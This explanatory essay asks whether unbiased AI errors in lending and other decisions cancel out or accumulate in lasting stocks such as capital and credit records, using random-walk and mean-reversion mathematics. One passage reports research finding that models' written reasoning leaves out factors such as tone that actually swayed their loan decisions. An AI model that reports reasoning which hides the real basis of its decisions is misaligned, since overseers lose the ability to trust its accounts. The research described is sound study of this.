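# When unbiased AI errors accumulate: random error in decisions that feed capital, reputations, precedents and rules

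## What are zero-mean errors, flows and stocks?

An AI system that makes thousands of decisions will get some wrong. If it errs in one direction about as often as in the other, the errors largely cancel in any count that restarts each day. They may not cancel when each decision adds to something that lasts, such as a firm's capital, a person's credit history or a body of case law. A bank's lending desk illustrates the terms from statistics and economics that distinguish these two situations.

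Suppose a bank uses a model to score each loan applicant's percentage chance of repaying, and lends to everyone who scores 80 or more. The right score is the one that a full review of the same facts would give. The model misses it by about 5 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. On a day with 1,000 applications, a full review would approve 600. The model refuses 30 of those 600, including a plumber whose right score is 82. It also approves 30 people whom the review would have refused, including a florist whose right score is 78. The approval rate is 60 percent, the same as it would be under a full review.

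That rate is a flow, a quantity counted per period, so Monday's decisions do not carry over into Tuesday's figure. The applicants' capital and credit histories are stocks, quantities that persist and that each decision changes. If e(t) is the error that period t contributes, the error in a flow at time t is e(t). The error in a stock is E(t) = E(t−1) + e(t), the sum of all errors so far, unless something removes old ones. A single refusal affects the approval rate only for that day, but its effect on the plumber's finances persists.

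Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how a loan affects a borrower's credit score. Repaying raises the score and defaulting lowers it, so a loan to someone with repayment chance p changes their score, on average, by p × gain − (1 − p) × loss. If the gain is 10 points and the loss is 40 (illustrative figures), a loan to the plumber (p = 0.82) would add 1 point on average, and a loan to the florist (p = 0.78) would take 1 point away. Wrongly refusing the plumber and wrongly approving the florist cancel out in the approval rate, but each mistake leaves that person's expected score a point lower than the right decision would have. So errors that balance as approvals and refusals may not balance in the stock. To have no average effect on the stock, they would have to balance in its units, which here are points of credit score.

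Liu and colleagues followed a single round of lending and thought it plausible that over longer periods the wider economy would outweigh the lender's choices. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, let applicants return, so the same lending rule is applied to a population that its earlier decisions have changed. *Credit and entrepreneurs' income*, by Delis, Fringuellotti and colleagues, estimates how much one decision can matter to a borrower by using a bank's score cutoff to compare accepted and rejected small-business applicants. After five years, acceptance had raised applicants' real income by 11 percent, mostly through what they did with the borrowed money. Applicants near a cutoff are also those for whom a few points of scoring error can change the decision.

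### Error, bias and noise

An error is the difference between the score the model gave and the right score. Bias is the average error over some set of cases, and noise is the scatter around that average. Errors are zero-mean over a stated set of cases if they average zero across that set. Errors are independent if knowing one gives no information about the next.

Zero mean and independence are separate properties that are easy to confuse. For example, a coin toss each morning might in effect determine whether a model scores every applicant that day 5 points too high or 5 points too low. The model's errors would average roughly zero over a year, but all the errors within a given day would be the same.

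The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone measures the same thing repeatedly. Random error is the difference between a measurement and the average of infinitely many repetitions, and any difference between that average and the true value is systematic error. Random error therefore has a mean of zero more or less by definition, so saying that a model's random errors are zero-mean doesn't show that its scores are right on average. A model could score the plumber at 77 on average for ever, even if the true score were different, and its random errors around 77 would still have a mean of zero.

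### Zero on average over what?

Now suppose the model gives the florist 83 and the plumber 77 every time it scores their applications. Over repeated runs, it has a bias of +5 for the florist and −5 for the plumber, with no noise. Averaged across the two applicants, its error is zero. The term "zero-mean" is therefore incomplete unless we say what the errors are averaged over.

Much research on AI error averages over repeated runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into squared bias and variance. They held the model and the task fixed and varied only the random sampling and, in some tests, the examples in the prompt. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error due to variance. By this measure, the florist's and the plumber's errors are pure bias, 25 squared points each, although an auditor who only averaged the bank's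 errors over applicants would report no bias.

A quirk is a model's repeatable tendency to err in a direction that may change with the context. It differs from run-to-run noise because it recurs when the model evaluates the same application again, and from an overall bias because it may help one applicant and hurt the next.

The closest evidence to the loan example comes from Priest (2026), *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, which used language models to rewrite US consumers' complaints against financial firms in 36 styles. The models were told to keep every fact while suggesting writers of different age, education, social status and place. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. On 1,000 held-out complaints, the gaps between style groups in the rate of monetary remedies were all within half a percentage point. Yet two versions of the same complaint received different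 decisions about money in 2.6 to 6.3 percent of pairs, depending on the system. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a group gap, but each one still affects the person who wrote the complaint.

Little of this was due to chance variation between runs. One of the systems, Jev, returns probabilities over the possible remedies, so Priest could measure how far they moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, scoring the identical text twice moved them by 0.021, reversing the order of the answer options by 0.058, and rewording the complaint by about 0.09. Most of the movement therefore came with the wording and would presumably recur whenever the same text was submitted, which makes it closer to a consistent quirk than to random noise. The result has two caveats. The group gaps were small but not zero, since older, better-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better. Some rewrites also changed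 a fact, and two outside models flagged material changes in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of them. However, in the two systems that Priest rechecked without the flagged rewrites, over 90 percent of the disagreement about money remained, though the estimate for Jev was imprecise.

A quirk can change sign for reasons that have nothing to do with the applicant. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested whether negative or positive material in a model's context makes its later decisions more or less cautious. The average over five open-weight models moved in the expected direction under each of six prompt formats, but the average response of one of them, Gemma, to negative material reversed direction between some formats. Priest tested a remedy that rewrote every complaint into one plain style. It nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps, but two of Jev's gaps, for age and education,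 changed sign.

Some repeatable tendencies do not average out across tasks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searched seven models for influences on decisions that the models' written reasoning left out. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, a more formal tone raised approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points in two sizes of Gemma 3, and the method flagged no such effect in the other five models. The effects of tone and language did not carry over consistently to hiring or university admissions, but every gender or ethnicity effect that the method flagged, in all three tasks, favoured women or minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the test cases may have influenced the apparent direction. If the direction is real, averaging over tasks will not remove the bias, and the argument about zero-mean errors does not apply to it.

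Averaging can remove only the error that varies across the results being averaged. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance that comes from the choice of questions from the variance between predictions on the same question, and argues that researchers must specify which one they mean. *Brittlebench* (2026) adds a third component, the variance from rewordings that keep the meaning. Averaging repeated runs of a model reduces only the variance between runs. On a coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on the same problem, depending on the model, so repetition could not remove most of the variance in single-run scores.

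Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the general rule. Leaving out the terms for interactions, and for the choice of model, the variance of an average score is

variance between cases / N + variance between prompts / V + variance between runs / (N × V × R)

for N cases, V wordings of the prompt and R runs of each. A bank that uses a single prompt has V = 1, and no number of applicants will shrink the middle term. The choice of model works the same way. When Messing applied the method to safety ratings by three AI judges, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average rating, and noise between repeated runs for less than half a percent. Errors that all copies of a model share are therefore a problem of their own.

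The same goes for versions of a model. If this year's version underrates plumbers and next year's overrates them, the error may be zero-mean over versions, but a plumber who applied this year was assessed only by the version that underrates plumbers.

The last average, the most important one for stocks, is taken over whole histories. If the bank's first ten years happened a thousand times, with the model's noise and quirks drawn afresh each time, the plumber would get the loan in the first year in some histories and never in others. The town lives through only one history, and the error in its business capital could be large in most of them even if it averaged zero over all thousand.

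### The claim to test

Zero-mean errors favour no side on average. When AI decisions with such errors feed a flow, the errors average out over many decisions. If the decisions instead feed a stock, and nothing pulls the stock back towards the right level, its total error tends to move further from zero over time. In the simplest case, the total error tends to grow with the square root of the number of decisions, provided the errors are reasonably independent. Whether real stocks lack such a pull is an empirical question, and the answer differs between institutions.

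The question arises from work on the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that this could happen as AI systems take over more of the decisions that shape lasting institutions. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that reinforces the loss but omit the feedback that would check it. In those scenarios, trends and incentives push institutions in one direction, whereas accumulated zero-mean error would move them even without such a push, though in no particular direction.

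No author seems to have made the stock-and-flow argument for AI directly. Hägele and colleagues come closest, observing that variance typically builds up over a model's course of action unless something actively corrects it, and that actions in the world are often irreversible. In their tests, averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, but they consider this impractical where nobody can reset the world and try again. They discuss one system working through one task, not the capital or precedents that many separate decisions leave behind. They also offer the buildup of variance as a motivating observation and did not test the mechanism.

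Other work on accumulation starts from errors that are biased in one direction, or from something other than error. *Position* (2026), a call to align AI with human aspirations, warns of small nudges away from accuracy and honesty that compound over billions of uses. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) is closer in structure to the argument for zero-mean errors. It argues that the order and persistence of interactions matter and that a later step can correct an earlier mistake, but its institutional example is a decision bias that recurs across many cases. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), a person's skill and their reliance on AI persist, and skill decays through disuse whether or not the AI errs. Anyone who wants the argument for zero-mean errors has to assemble it from older results in probability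 theory, economics, law and social experiments.

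## Why does the same noise average out in a flow and build up in a stock?

Suppose each of the bank's loan decisions leaves the town's business capital either $1,000 above or $1,000 below what the right decision would have produced. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the errors are independent. Each error then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation, s, of $1,000.

Adding a second error does not double the spread, because the two partly cancel. The square of their sum is e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂. The first two terms average s² each, and the last averages zero, since the errors agree in sign as often as they disagree. The variance of the sum is therefore 2s², and every further decision adds another s². After n decisions,

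spread of the total error = s√n

spread of the average error = s√n / n = s/√n

The two results differ only because the approval rate is a count divided by n, the number of applications, while the town's capital is not divided by the number of loan decisions behind it. As applications accumulate, the error in the approval rate therefore shrinks and the error in the capital grows.

After 100 decisions, the average error has a spread of $100 and the total error has a spread of $10,000. After 10,000 decisions, the average's spread has fallen to $10 and the total's has risen to $100,000. Most of the error in the total still cancels, since 10,000 errors in the same direction would come to $10 million, a hundred times the spread. But the part that doesn't cancel keeps growing. After any large number of decisions, the total error is within one spread of zero in about two-thirds of possible histories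 (Border 2021, *Simple Random Walk*), so after 10,000 decisions the town would be more than $100,000 out in about a third of them.

The statistician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times while interned in Denmark during the Second World War. According to ProfMatt's *Nazis, oto-laryngologists, the King of Belgium and dinosaurs*, he got 44 heads in the first 100 tosses, 6 fewer than expected, and 5,067 in the full 10,000, 67 more than expected. The gap in the count grew elevenfold, while the gap in the percentage fell from 6 points to 0.67. Lecture notes from UC Santa Cruz (2017) give the typical error in the number of heads as √n/2, or 5 after 100 tosses and 50 after 10,000, so Kerrich's results were ordinary. A single run can only illustrate this pattern, since another could have ended at exactly 5,000 heads.

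The same arithmetic applies in navigation. A modern gyroscope measures how fast a vehicle is turning, and the navigation system adds up the readings to find the vehicle's heading, so the heading is a stock. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, derives the square-root law for this sum and applies it to a small Honeywell gyroscope. The gyroscope's noise gives the heading a spread of 0.2 degrees after one hour and 0.28 degrees after two, because doubling the time multiplies the spread by √2.

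### Why later errors do not repay earlier ones

Suppose the first 100 decisions happen to leave the town $10,000 over the right level. Each later error is as likely to add to this excess as to reduce it, whatever came before, so the expected total error stays at $10,000. In symbols, E(S(t+k) | S(t)) = S(t), where S(t) is the total error after t decisions and k is the number of further decisions. After another 9,900 decisions, the expected average error has fallen from $100 to $1, because the same $10,000 is divided by 10,000 decisions instead of 100.

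The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run in one direction makes a reversal more likely. It appeals to people partly because they underestimate how often long runs occur. Chance's *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy* calculates that 100 tosses of a fair coin have a 97.2 percent chance of containing a run of at least five heads or five tails, and a 31.5 percent chance of containing a run of at least eight. Eight errors in a row in borrowers' favour would be unremarkable in a bank's records, and would give no reason to expect eight against them.

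Border proves that the total error in this model is certain to return to zero, and to do so infinitely often. However, the average wait for a return is infinite. The chance that the total has not yet returned to zero is about 8 percent after 100 decisions and 0.8 percent after 10,000. This chance falls so slowly that rare, very long waits make the average infinite. University of Jena's *lessons from coin tosses* applies this to an investor whose shares have dropped by one euro. If the price follows a fair random walk, the investor will eventually recover the loss, but the average time to recovery is infinite.

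### How long one side can stay ahead

The errors are symmetric, so one might expect the town to spend about half its history above the right level and half below. In fact an even split is the least likely outcome, as LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws* shows. Over a long history, the probability that the total spends no more than a fraction x of the time above zero is approximately

(2/π) × arcsin(√x)

This is the arcsine law, which Ackelsberg (2018) proves and tabulates in *What is the Arcsine Law?* The total has a 0.205 chance of spending no more than a tenth of the time above zero, and the same chance of spending no more than a tenth of the time below it. So in about 41 percent of histories, the total is on one side of zero at least 90 percent of the time. In just over half, it is on one side at least 85 percent of the time. This happens because a total that has drifted far from zero usually needs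 many steps to get back, and all of those steps count towards the side it is on.

*The Arcsine Distribution* (Rycroft, 2006) contrasts a single random walker with a crowd of them. Among a thousand towns with this kind of bank, about half would be above the right level of capital at any given moment, but the residents of any one town would probably spend most of their lives on one side of it. Border adds that the running total has an even chance of never touching zero in the second half of its history, however long that history is. A bank that has lent for 20 years would therefore have an even chance of having kept the town's capital on the same side of the right level for the whole of the last ten.

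A long lead is therefore weak evidence of bias. Ackelsberg gives the example of an investment that has been in profit for 75 percent of its life. An investment whose gains and losses are pure chance has a one in three probability of doing at least that well. Similar results hold for errors that don't behave like coin flips, as long as they are independent, average zero and come from one distribution. Ackelsberg also cites work by Clauset, Kogan and Redner, which found that leads in professional basketball games follow the arcsine law. The law applies only if nothing pulls the total back towards zero.

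So far the error has been a single number, but a town has many stocks. Suppose an auditor separately tracks the errors in the capital of its builders, shops and restaurants. The combined error is a point in three dimensions, and it is zero only when all three errors are zero. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a simple random walk, which takes a unit step in a random direction along one axis at a time, is certain to return to its starting point in one or two dimensions but not in three or more. In three dimensions, the chance of returning is about 34 percent. *Pólya's Random Walk Theorem* (Novak, 2013) gives a short proof of the theorem.

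Each of the three errors would still eventually return to zero, and any two would eventually be zero at the same time, but all three might never be zero together again. None of the errors is larger as a result, since each still grows with the square root of the number of decisions that feed it. Losing the assurance of an eventual return matters little, because the average wait was already infinite.

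### When does bias overtake noise?

Suppose the bank's model also has a slight bias, so that each decision adds an extra b = $10 to the town's capital on average. That is 1 percent of s, too little to notice in a single decision. The bias always has the same sign, so over n decisions it adds b × n to the total, while the spread from the noise is s√n. The two are equal when n = (s/b)², which here is 10,000 decisions.

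| Decisions | Spread of the average error | Spread of the total error | Total from a bias of $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $1 million | $10 million |

Noise is the larger part of the accumulated error until the crossover, when bias overtakes it. With a bias of 10 percent of s, that would happen after only 100 decisions. This limits the argument about zero-mean errors, because a model that makes millions of decisions needs an extremely small bias for noise to remain the larger part.

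Hägele and colleagues report the share of a model's error that comes from variance. When errors are measured as squares, the ratio of variance to squared bias is also the crossover number, the number of decisions after which accumulated bias overtakes accumulated noise. If 99 percent of a model's error is variance, the ratio is 99 to 1, so a bias that always pointed the same way would overtake the noise after 99 decisions. But Hägele and colleagues measure bias question by question, and biases on different questions may offset each other, so the crossover for a mixed stream of decisions could come much later.

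The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high share of variance in a model's error doesn't show that the remaining bias is harmless. It gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the formula above, the accumulated bias would exceed the accumulated noise after a billion decisions. Whether a small bias is negligible therefore depends on how many decisions feed the same stock.

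Noise still matters even though a constant bias eventually causes more error, because the bias is easier to remove once someone has measured it. Woodman notes that an engineer can leave a gyroscope still, average its output over a long period, and subtract the result from every later reading. The engineer can't do the same for noise, because its value in each later reading is unknown in advance. In Woodman's simulations of a small navigation unit, rapid zero-mean noise in the gyroscopes contributed more to the overall drift than any other source of noise.

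But finding a small bias takes a lot of data. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, needed 350,757 flips to study a tendency too slight for ordinary coin-tossers to notice. With that many flips, chance moves the percentage landing on the starting side by less than a tenth of a point. An auditor would need about 40,000 decisions, four times the crossover number, to detect the bank's $10 bias at two standard deviations. By then the bias would account for more of the town's accumulated error than the noise does.

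### Does the error matter if the stock grows too?

The main objection to the argument is that stocks usually grow too. If a stock grows in proportion to the number of decisions, the accumulated error keeps growing but becomes a smaller and smaller share of the stock. Suppose each decision also adds $1,000 to the town's capital on average. After 100 decisions the capital is $100,000 with a spread of $10,000, or 10 percent. After 10,000 decisions it is $10 million with a spread of $100,000, or 1 percent, and after a million decisions the spread is 0.1 percent.

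For many purposes, the percentage error is the right measure. A town with $9.9 million or $10.1 million of business capital is much the same as one with $10 million, and its residents would have little reason to care that the absolute error had grown tenfold since the early days. Where the objection applies, the accumulated error is real but unimportant. However, the objection assumes that errors stay the same size as the stock grows. Errors that scale with the stock, as errors in investment returns do, need not shrink as a percentage.

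Economists have argued over a similar question since 1963, when Paul Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* described a bet he had offered colleagues at lunch. A single coin toss would pay $200 for a win and cost $100 for a loss. One colleague refused but offered to take 100 such bets. The series has an expected gain of $5,000, a standard deviation of $1,500 and a better than 99 percent chance of coming out ahead. Samuelson replied that the worst possible loss had also risen, to $10,000. He then proved that anyone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to, must also refuse the series.

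That condition is demanding. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common, and Samuelson had conceded in a footnote that a long series could be worth taking if the single bet became acceptable at higher incomes. This supports the objection, since someone can reasonably accept a growing absolute spread when the expected gain grows faster. But the gain in those bets comes from favourable odds, and zero-mean errors bring no gain. Ross's result could justify using a noisy model that makes good loans over making no loans, but it gives no reason to be indifferent between that model and a more accurate one.

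Samuelson also distinguished adding risks from subdividing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers doubles the range of its possible losses. Each of the insurer's owners becomes safer when more owners share the same risk. The bank's errors add up in the town's capital, but nobody splits them among the townspeople. The 1 percent spread applies to the town as a whole. If only four loan decisions ever affect the plumber's business, the spread for that business is 50 percent of what those decisions were expected to add.

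Some stocks have no growing total to compare the error with. If two equally good firms borrow from the bank, correct decisions would keep the difference in their capital at zero. Errors widen the spread of that difference as decisions accumulate, and only the sign of the difference determines which firm is ahead. The same is true of a score or legal standard that should stay constant.

The absolute error also matters wherever there is a fixed limit. Suppose a firm has a reserve of $100,000 that rises or falls by $1,000 with each decision, at even odds. The chance that the reserve runs out within 10,000 decisions is about 32 percent. This is twice the chance that 10,000 such decisions would end in a net loss of at least $100,000, because a firm that has failed doesn't benefit from later gains. The chance of failure rises to about 62 percent within 40,000 decisions, and failure is certain if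 the decisions continue indefinitely.

Even a little growth can greatly reduce the chance of running out of money. When p, the chance of a gain, is above one half, Border's formula gives the chance of ever hitting zero as ((1 − p)/p)^m, where m is the reserve measured in steps. With a 51 percent chance of a gain, the firm with $100,000 in reserve has less than a 2 percent chance of ever failing, while a firm with $10,000 has a 67 percent chance.

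## When does a stock forget its errors?

A running total of errors grows without limit only if each error stays in it for good. In many real stocks, old errors fade. If the bank wrongly lends a restaurant the money for an oven, the town has one oven too many until the oven wears out. Mean reversion has a similar effect, because it pulls a stock back towards a reference level.

The simplest model of mean reversion has one parameter. Let d(t) be the stock's deviation from its right level in period t. Then

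d(t+1) = r × d(t) + e(t+1)

where e(t+1) is the new error and r is the fraction of the old deviation that survives from one period to the next. If r is 1, nothing fades and the deviation is a random walk. If r is 0, each period starts afresh, as in a flow.

The new error is independent of the old deviation, so their variances add. Multiplying the deviation by r multiplies its variance by r². If V(t) is the variance of the deviation and s is the standard deviation of one period's error, then V(t+1) = r²V(t) + s². When r is below 1, the variance rises until the amount that fades each period, (1 − r²)V, equals the s² that new errors add. It therefore settles at

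V = s² / (1 − r²)

When r is 1, the variance never settles. For r between 0 and 1, a single error shrinks to r^k of its original size after k periods, so its half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(r) periods.

| r | Half-life of an error | Spread after 10 periods | Spread after 100 periods | Spread after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 periods | 2.2s | 2.3s | 2.3s |
| 0.99 | 69 periods | 3.0s | 6.6s | 7.1s |
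| 1 | none | 3.2s | 10s | 32s |

Suppose the bank makes 100 loan decisions a month with the same $1,000 errors as before, so the total of one month's errors has a spread of $10,000. If 10 percent of the accumulated deviation fades each month, the spread levels off at about $23,000. If 1 percent fades, it levels off at about $71,000. If nothing fades, it reaches $316,000 after 1,000 months, or 83 years, and is still growing.

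After ten months, though, a stock that loses 1 percent of its deviation each month has a spread only 4 percent smaller than a random walk's. Over any period much shorter than its half-life, a stock that loses its errors slowly behaves almost like a random walk. How the half-life compares with the time people care about therefore matters more than whether r is exactly 1. If errors in a town's capital had a half-life of 50 years, a shopkeeper with a 20-year career would see little of the recovery.

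Mean reversion also limits bias, more strongly than it limits noise. A constant bias of b per period settles at b/(1 − r). The bias of $10 per decision comes to $1,000 a month. In a pure running total, it overtakes the noise after 10,000 decisions. With r = 0.99, it settles at $100,000, still more than the spread of the noise. With r = 0.9, it settles at $10,000, less than half the spread of the noise, and never overtakes it.

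### What supplies the pull?

Depreciation can shrink an error even if nobody knows the right level. Imagine two copies of the town, one with the bank's errors and one without. If machines lose 1 percent of their value each month and new investment is the same in both towns, the difference in the value of their machines also shrinks by 1 percent a month. If each restaurant instead replaces its ovens as they wear out, a restaurant with an extra oven will continue to have an extra oven, and r will be close to 1 even though no single oven lasts long.

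Competition can correct the total number of people in a trade without correcting the errors made about individuals. When a town has too few plumbers, plumbing prices are high, which attracts new plumbers and other lenders. The number of plumbers recovers, but a plumber who was refused a bank loan may not be among them.

With expiry, an error counts in full until a fixed date and then disappears, as it does where credit files drop a default after a set number of years. If a record holds the last k periods, the spread of its total error settles at s√k, so a six-year file of monthly errors has a spread of about 8.5s.

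Errors that exist only in people's memories disappear when those people leave. A loan officer who distrusts the florist because of an old mistake eventually retires, although a written file can pass the mistake on to a successor. People can also create a pull deliberately, by auditing or resetting a stock, or by keeping original data when they retrain a model.

### Random weather and a slow ocean

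Climate science offers a physical case in which researchers could measure both the random errors and the pull. Climate records vary more over long periods than over short ones, and Hasselmann (1976), in *Stochastic climate models*, showed that ordinary weather could produce this pattern. Some researchers had attributed it to outside causes, such as changes in the sun's activity, and others to feedbacks that tip the climate from one state into another.

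Weather changes over days, whereas oceans, ice sheets and vegetation respond over months, years or longer. The slow parts of the climate therefore add up many short, nearly independent pushes. Hasselmann compared them to a heavy particle that wanders because much lighter particles keep hitting it. Without any pull back toward its starting state, the climate's spread around that state would grow with the square root of time. Hasselmann estimated that ice cover would then change within about a century by as much as it does in an ice age.

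Real ice cover is far more stable than that, so something must be limiting its variation. Hasselmann concluded that researchers should look for stabilising feedbacks that offset the weather's constant disturbances, rather than feedbacks that amplify small ones. By the same reasoning, if an institution that relies on a noisy model is stable, its stability needs explaining.

Frankignoul and Hasselmann (1977), in *Stochastic climate models, Part II*, quantified the theory for sea surface temperature. They treated the top of the ocean as a well-mixed layer that exchanges heat with the air, and tested this on about 16 years of records from a weather ship in the North Atlantic. If nothing opposed it, the random heat exchange there would give the water temperature a spread of 1.7 °C within a year and, by the square-root law, more than 5 °C after ten years.

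But unusually warm water also loses heat faster. The records fitted a pull back toward the average with a time constant of 4.5 months, so half of any deviation is gone in about three months. Together, these figures imply that the spread levels off at about 0.75 °C. The ship also recorded wind and air temperature, so Frankignoul and Hasselmann could compare the size of the random pushes with that of the sea's response. The two agreed if the mixed layer was 100 metres deep, which is typical there.

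A 25-year temperature record for the North Pacific showed both regimes. The average squared change in temperature between two dates at first grew linearly with the time between them, as in a random walk, and then levelled off. But in monthly averages of the same data, deviations faded faster in the first six months than later, so a single value of r could not fully describe them.

Frankignoul and Hasselmann had also calculated the pull from the physics of heat exchange, assuming a fixed air temperature. This gave a time constant of 1.7 months, much shorter than the 4.5 months in the records. In reality, warm water warms the air above it, which narrows the temperature difference that drives the heat loss. The pull weakens when the reference level follows the stock. The same could happen if the bank checked a firm's credit score against those of similar firms. If the same model had scored them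 all too high, the bank would find little to correct.

### Why short records cannot settle the question

Economists usually have to estimate r from the history of the stock itself, which is difficult, as a long dispute over national output shows. Until the early 1980s, most economists treated booms and recessions as temporary departures from a steady growth trend. In *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, Nelson and Plosser (1982) could not reject r = 1 for a range of economic series. Statisticians call r = 1 a unit root. If output has a unit root, part of every shock to it is permanent, and it has no fixed trend to return to.

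Failing to reject r = 1 does not show that r is 1. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined the Nelson and Plosser evidence and found that models with and without a unit root described many of the series very differently. Rudebusch (1993), in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP*, then asked whether the standard test could tell two such models apart. Both fitted US output per person from 1948 to 1988 about equally well, but in one, 85 percent of a shock had faded after five years, while in the other, the shock was permanent and eventually grew to about 1.6 times its original size.

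Rudebusch simulated 10,000 histories from each model and ran the test on every one. The result was at least as unfavourable to permanent shocks as the real one in 15 percent of the histories where shocks were permanent, and at least as favourable to them in 22 percent of those where shocks were temporary. Economists usually reject a model only when such a figure is below 5 or 10 percent, so forty years of data could not rule out either model.

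A stock with r = 0.98 is hard to distinguish from one with r = 1 because the pull is small compared with the noise. If each new error has a standard deviation of s, a typical deviation for such a stock is 5s, and it shrinks by only 0.1s per period. An estimate of r from n periods has a standard error of roughly √((1 − r²)/n). For r = 0.98 and 100 periods, that is 0.02, as large as the gap between 0.98 and 1. Halving the standard error would take 400 periods.

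We need a longer history to tell more reliably whether a stock forgets its errors, because measuring more often barely helps. A stock that keeps 98 percent of its deviation each quarter keeps about 99.3 percent each month. Monthly figures give three times as many observations and cut the standard error to a third, but the shortfall from 100 percent that we are trying to detect also shrinks to a third.

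Short records also make errors in a stock appear to fade faster than they do. In Rudebusch's simulations of 160 periods, a true r of 0.95 produced an average estimate of 0.90. That estimate implies a half-life of about 7 periods, but the true half-life is about 14. An analyst could easily report that errors fade quickly, and then run a test that cannot rule out that they last for ever.

The two possibilities look alike in the short run but differ in the long run. In *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, Cochrane (1991) simulated 100-period histories with r = 0.98 and forecast each one twice, once with an estimated r and once with r fixed at 1. One period ahead, the average squared error was 1.03 for both methods. Fifty periods ahead, it was 36.9 with the estimated r and 55.3 with r fixed at 1. Good short-term forecasts are therefore poor evidence about whether a stock's errors are permanent.

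No finite record, however long, can show whether a stock has a unit root, as Cochrane argued in *A critique of the application of unit root tests* (1991). Any series with a unit root is the sum of a random walk and a part that settles down, and the random walk can be arbitrarily small. Suppose one stock keeps 2 percent of every error forever and loses the rest within a month, while another keeps every error in full for 50 years and then drops it. Only the first has a unit root, but for most of a lifetime the second would be much further from its right level.

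Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, asked whether economists know if output has a unit root, and whether they should care. Their entire abstract reads "No, and maybe not." They found that a small change in the number of terms in the statistical model could switch the answer for US output from permanent to temporary shocks. In their view, the relative size of permanent and temporary shocks is what matters to people making economic decisions, and knowing whether output has a unit root reveals little about that.

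*Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* disputes this view, calling it a "sleepy consensus", and argues that tests over long spans can be informative even for US output. That is consistent with the arithmetic, in which the length of the history is what counts. The paper adds that the distinction matters for forecasting, because the two models predict different long-run paths.

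A very long history can help distinguish a random walk from a series that forgets its errors slowly. Cochrane notes that standard tests on modern interest rate data usually find a unit root. Yet rates were about 6 percent in both the Middle Ages and 1991. A random walk would almost certainly have left the ordinary range over so long a period, while a series with a yearly r of 0.99 would easily have stayed within it.

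Another problem with long histories is that the reference level may have moved. Cochrane cites work by the economist Pierre Perron in which US output seems to have a unit root when compared with a single straight trend, but returns to trend if the trend is allowed one break at the Great Depression. Similarly, the bank's auditor would have to know how the right level of capital had changed before judging whether the errors had faded.

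These disputes concern shocks to whole economies, so they do not show how fast mistakes by a lender or a model fade. They do suggest that the auditor should not rely on the town's capital figures alone. With r = 0.99, ten years of monthly figures would give a standard error of about 0.013, too large to distinguish a fade of 1 percent a month from none. The auditor would learn more by following the applicants whom the bank wrongly refused or approved, and measuring how much of the difference remained after one, five and ten years.

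## When can an early error decide the outcome?

In the model of mean reversion, each deviation is multiplied by r every period. If r is above 1, deviations grow and the process is self-reinforcing. This could happen if a firm with more capital found it easier to borrow, and so pulled further ahead. The earliest errors then affect the outcome most, because they have had the longest time to grow. When r is 1, all errors matter equally, and when r is below 1, recent errors matter most. The table shows how much of the variance after 100 periods comes from the first ten errors and the last ten.

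| r | From the first ten errors | From the last ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost none | 88% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 85% | almost none |

With r = 1.1, the first error has grown about 12,500-fold by the hundredth period. No firm's capital could grow that fast for long, so models of self-reinforcement usually use shares of a total, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

### An urn with one red ball and one blue ball

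The best-known of these models is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each ball could stand for a loan to one of two equally good builders, with one colour for each builder. If the bank's model cannot tell the builders apart on merit, it might choose between them at random, with each builder's chance proportional to the number of loans they have already received.

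The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues also have a chance of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls.

After n draws, the number of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n + 1. Any particular order of k red and n − k blue draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives the probability of k red draws, which is 1/(n + 1) whatever k is.

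As the draws continue, the share of red settles at a random value, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. One urn may settle at 12 percent red and another at 71 percent. In a fifth of urns, one colour ends up with more than 90 percent of the balls.

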